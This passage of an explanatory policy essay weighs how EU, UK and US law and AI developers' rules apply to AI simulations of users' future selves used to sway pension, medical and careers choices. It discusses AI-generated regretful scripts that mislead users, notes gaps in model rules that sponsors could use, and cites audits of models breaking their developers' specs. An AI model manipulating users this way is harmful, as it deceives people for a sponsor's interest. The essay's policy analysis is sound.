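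The offender sessions are the hardest of the five to judge, because the men may have the most to gain but are also the least able to refuse. Even on transparency, the sessions pass only if each man knows beforehand whether his supervising officer will read his answers. If a probation service asked about stealing and drug use, as the Dutch researchers did, a candid answer could amount to a confession.

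### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to give companies more time to meet its rules on high-risk systems, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the changes didn't suspend the existing bans. The Act wouldn't cover a British provider that served only British customers, so suppose Ana's provider also offers its app in Ireland.

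Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 5(1)(a). The ban has four elements, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that it applies only when a system meets all of them.

The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal technique or one that is "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The Act covers a system with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, even though "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend to manipulate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended manipulation. If software found by trial and error a script in which the future self expresses regret, that script could therefore meet this condition, although there is no manipulator on Noggle's account.

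The technique must also materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Nobody can prove this about Ana individually, but the provider's tests could show it for customers as a group. Suppose 20 per cent of customers raise their contributions after seeing plain figures, and 32 per cent do so after the regretful session. If the session put nobody off, more than a third of those who raised their contributions after it did so because of it.

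Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), though the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that these aren't binding. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may find quitting stressful, but the Commission doesn't count that as significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

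| Element | Regretful pension session | Clinic's advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably deceptive, since it misleads Ana about what saving can change | Deceptive if the software exaggerates the ageing or the treatment |
| Distorted behaviour | Yes, if more people save than with plain figures | Yes, if it brings bookings that an ordinary advertisement wouldn't |
| Impaired decision | Probably, since Ana misjudges what £75 a month would buy | Less clear, since a patient sees the price and then a doctor |
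| Likely significant harm | Not if she can spare the money, since she gains about £60,000 | Possible, through complications, debt or distress |
| Banned? | Probably not | Only if a regulator can show both deception and serious harm |

If the simulated Ana recommended the overpriced fund instead, the likely loss of £41,000 would probably count as significant harm, and the ban would apply. Under the Act, then, the ban depends on both the technique and its outcome, so this article doesn't protect someone who is deceived but ends up richer.

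Consent plays no part in that ban, but it is decisive in a related one. In July 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit and informed consent. Lawmakers evidently think that consent can make a fake nude acceptable, but that whether manipulation is wrong depends on harm.

The clinic is more at risk under Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability in a seriously harmful way. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban might cover advertisements aimed at people with body dysmorphia, but advertisements aimed at people whose marriages have just ended would be harder to bring under it.

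National authorities would enforce these bans against Ana's provider if it built its app on another company's model. The amending regulation the EU adopted in July gives its AI Office sole charge of systems whose makers also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. The Commission handles AI built into the largest platforms, which could include the clinic's advertising tool. A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

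### What the Act makes sponsors disclose

Article 50 contains the Act's disclosure duties. If an AI system talks to people, the company must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Companies must also mark synthetic images, sound and text in a format that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

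These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on sale by then had until 2 December 2026 to carry machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so their extension has just ended. The business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Ana's app could comply by telling her that the older woman is AI-generated, which she already knows. She won't see the machine-readable mark. The deepfake duty may not apply, because the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person or thing and would falsely appear authentic. Ana at 67 doesn't exist yet, and nobody would take her picture for a real photograph. The cloned voice does resemble an existing person, but Ana knows she never spoke those words. Article 50 doesn't require the provider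 to reveal the script or its fee.

### Faces, voices and data protection

Ana's selfie and voice recording are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and British law has nearly the same rules. The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data, but only when a company uses it to identify someone. An app that recognised Ana's voice to log her in would usually need her explicit consent. An app that copies her voice to talk to her about pensions probably isn't identifying her, so it could rely on another legal ground, even though most people would find the copying more intrusive.

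When a company relies on consent, the GDPR requires it to be specific, informed, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The law treats consent as doubtful when one side has much more power than the other, so the probation service would need another legal basis for its sessions. The clinic's viewers can object to direct marketing at any time, and the clinic must then stop using their data for it, but objecting doesn't help anyone who has already seen the picture.

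Data protection law mainly controls the data that goes into a simulation. The regretful script may violate the GDPR's general fairness requirement, but the detailed rules barely address whether a story is true. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, which as of July 2026 still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states have strict rules. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets individuals sue. People have sued shops under that law over online tools for virtually trying on glasses or make-up, which use technology similar to that used to age a selfie.

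### Consumer law in Europe and the United States

Consumer law comes closer to covering the regretful script. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from misleading or pressuring an average consumer into a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it doesn't require significant harm. A regulator could argue that the provider misled Ana by not telling her about the script, even though her pension grew. The directive also forbids traders from falsely posing as consumers. The simulated Ana sounds like a satisfied or regretful customer, though the provider could reply that nobody mistakes her for a real one.

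On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal would ban any trader's online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for infringements across much of the EU. Parliament and the member states haven't yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the law came into force.

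Several of its details matter for the five cases:

- Traders couldn't use profiling to set prices in a way likely to harm customers whom they know to be vulnerable, which could stop the insurer from charging the man with arthritis more.
- Paid influencers would have to label every recommendation as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The careers service's characters aren't influencers in the legal sense, but they do the same job.
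- The clinic couldn't use health data to choose whom to target. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out.

Vulnerability would have a broader meaning. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that it can come from personal circumstances as well as age or disability. That might cover people whose marriages have just ended. The paper also notes that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so a character that kept a lonely user talking for hours could break the rules without selling her anything.

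The EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal that the Commission put forward in September 2026, would require companies to avoid designing AI companions for minors that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a company could test for a harm that may appear only over time. The same difficulty would arise with a 17-year-old who talks to a simulation of her future self every evening.

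In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The careers service fits that description well. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The definition of unfairness combines two of the tests, because injury and benefit are outcomes, and whether people could reasonably have avoided the injury is close to a question about consent.

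Since October 2024 the FTC has also banned fake testimonials, including AI-generated ones from people who don't exist or never used the product. A simulated older self who praises a company's pension closely fits that description. But the rule forbids misrepresentation, so a company that clearly labels the character as a simulation would probably not violate it. The FTC's major cases on manipulative design have been more about interfaces than about what a character tells the user. In September 2025, for example, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling hard.

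Ana's strongest protection may be a British rule for financial firms. Since 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority has required the firms it regulates, which include many pension providers, to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. They must also act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and communicate in a way customers can understand. Under that rule, a bigger pension wouldn't excuse the regretful script, because the provider would still have to explain how misleading Ana about her hip was in good faith.

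### What AI developers promise

Most future-self products run on another company's language model, so the model developer's rules also apply. The life-path avatars used Anthropic's Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, includes non-manipulation in its standards of honesty. Under it, Claude may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This disclosure test is close to the publicity principle, and the bad hip would fail it.

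A sponsor could use two gaps in Anthropic's rules. First, the honesty standards cover sincere statements but not role-play that the user set up, and it is debatable whether Ana or her provider set up this role. Second, businesses that build on Claude can't have it manipulate users against their own interests, for instance with false urgency, but the provider would say that saving more is in Ana's interest.

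OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models prioritise instructions from OpenAI, then from developers, then from users. The careers service would be a developer in that chain, so its instruction to favour partner employers would outrank a user's wishes unless one of OpenAI's own rules prevented it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its safety framework covers, but that framework is about models capable of severe, large-scale harm.

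Rules for the model can do little about one-sided presentation. If the provider tells the model to play a woman who saved 5 per cent and regrets it, the model can't detect that Ana will never be shown the contented version.

Models also don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against such rules. A Claude model scored highest, with 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation and on giving regulated advice, a category that includes personal advice about pensions. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

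### Combining the tests

One could require consent and disclosure before a session and check outcomes afterwards. The sponsor would need valid consent and evidence that customers understood the disclosure notice, and a regulator could withdraw the product if people ended up worse off. This would stop the pension script, the careers service and the clinic's advertisement before they harmed anyone.

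The best objection is that it gives users too much to do. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes this complaint about the Digital Fairness Act in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights. If Ana had ten such apps and each asked her the four consent questions every year, she would have 40 decisions to make annually and would soon be pressing "yes" without reading. The check on outcomes would also come late for a product whose main result appears when the user is 67.

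Article 5 of the AI Act, by contrast, bans a technique only if it is both manipulative and seriously harmful. This excludes trivial cases, such as a mildly exaggerated shampoo advertisement. However, it also lets sponsors deceive people for their own good, and it would probably not cover the careers service, because nobody could prove that the student would have been happier as a nurse.

A regulator could also let good results make up for imperfect consent. If a large randomised trial found that the virtual reality sessions reduced reoffending, it would seem perverse to cancel them because some men had felt they couldn't refuse. But every sponsor would ask for the same allowance, and Ana's provider could defend its script by pointing to the bigger pension she would get. The regulator would need a firm limit, perhaps that good results can excuse some pressure to take part but never a false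 or slanted story. Even then, some men would feel pressured into sessions that might mostly benefit other people.

All these combinations are meant to limit the effects of the sponsor's interest while leaving it in place. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes going further and banning designs that structurally subject users to a company's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. Applied strictly to simulated future selves, this could bar anyone who profits from the user's choice from writing the character. Such a rule would deal with the careers service case without the need to measure regret.

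But almost every business profits from its customers' choices, so a regulator would have to decide when that becomes subjection, and companies would contest its decisions. Someone else would also have to pay for the simulations. In Britain, the government's Money and Pensions Service, which is funded by levies on the industry, could pay for those about pensions. It would earn no fee from Ana, though a government worried about poor pensioners has its own reasons for wanting her to save. It would also have to get her to visit its website, whereas her pension provider already has an app on her phone.
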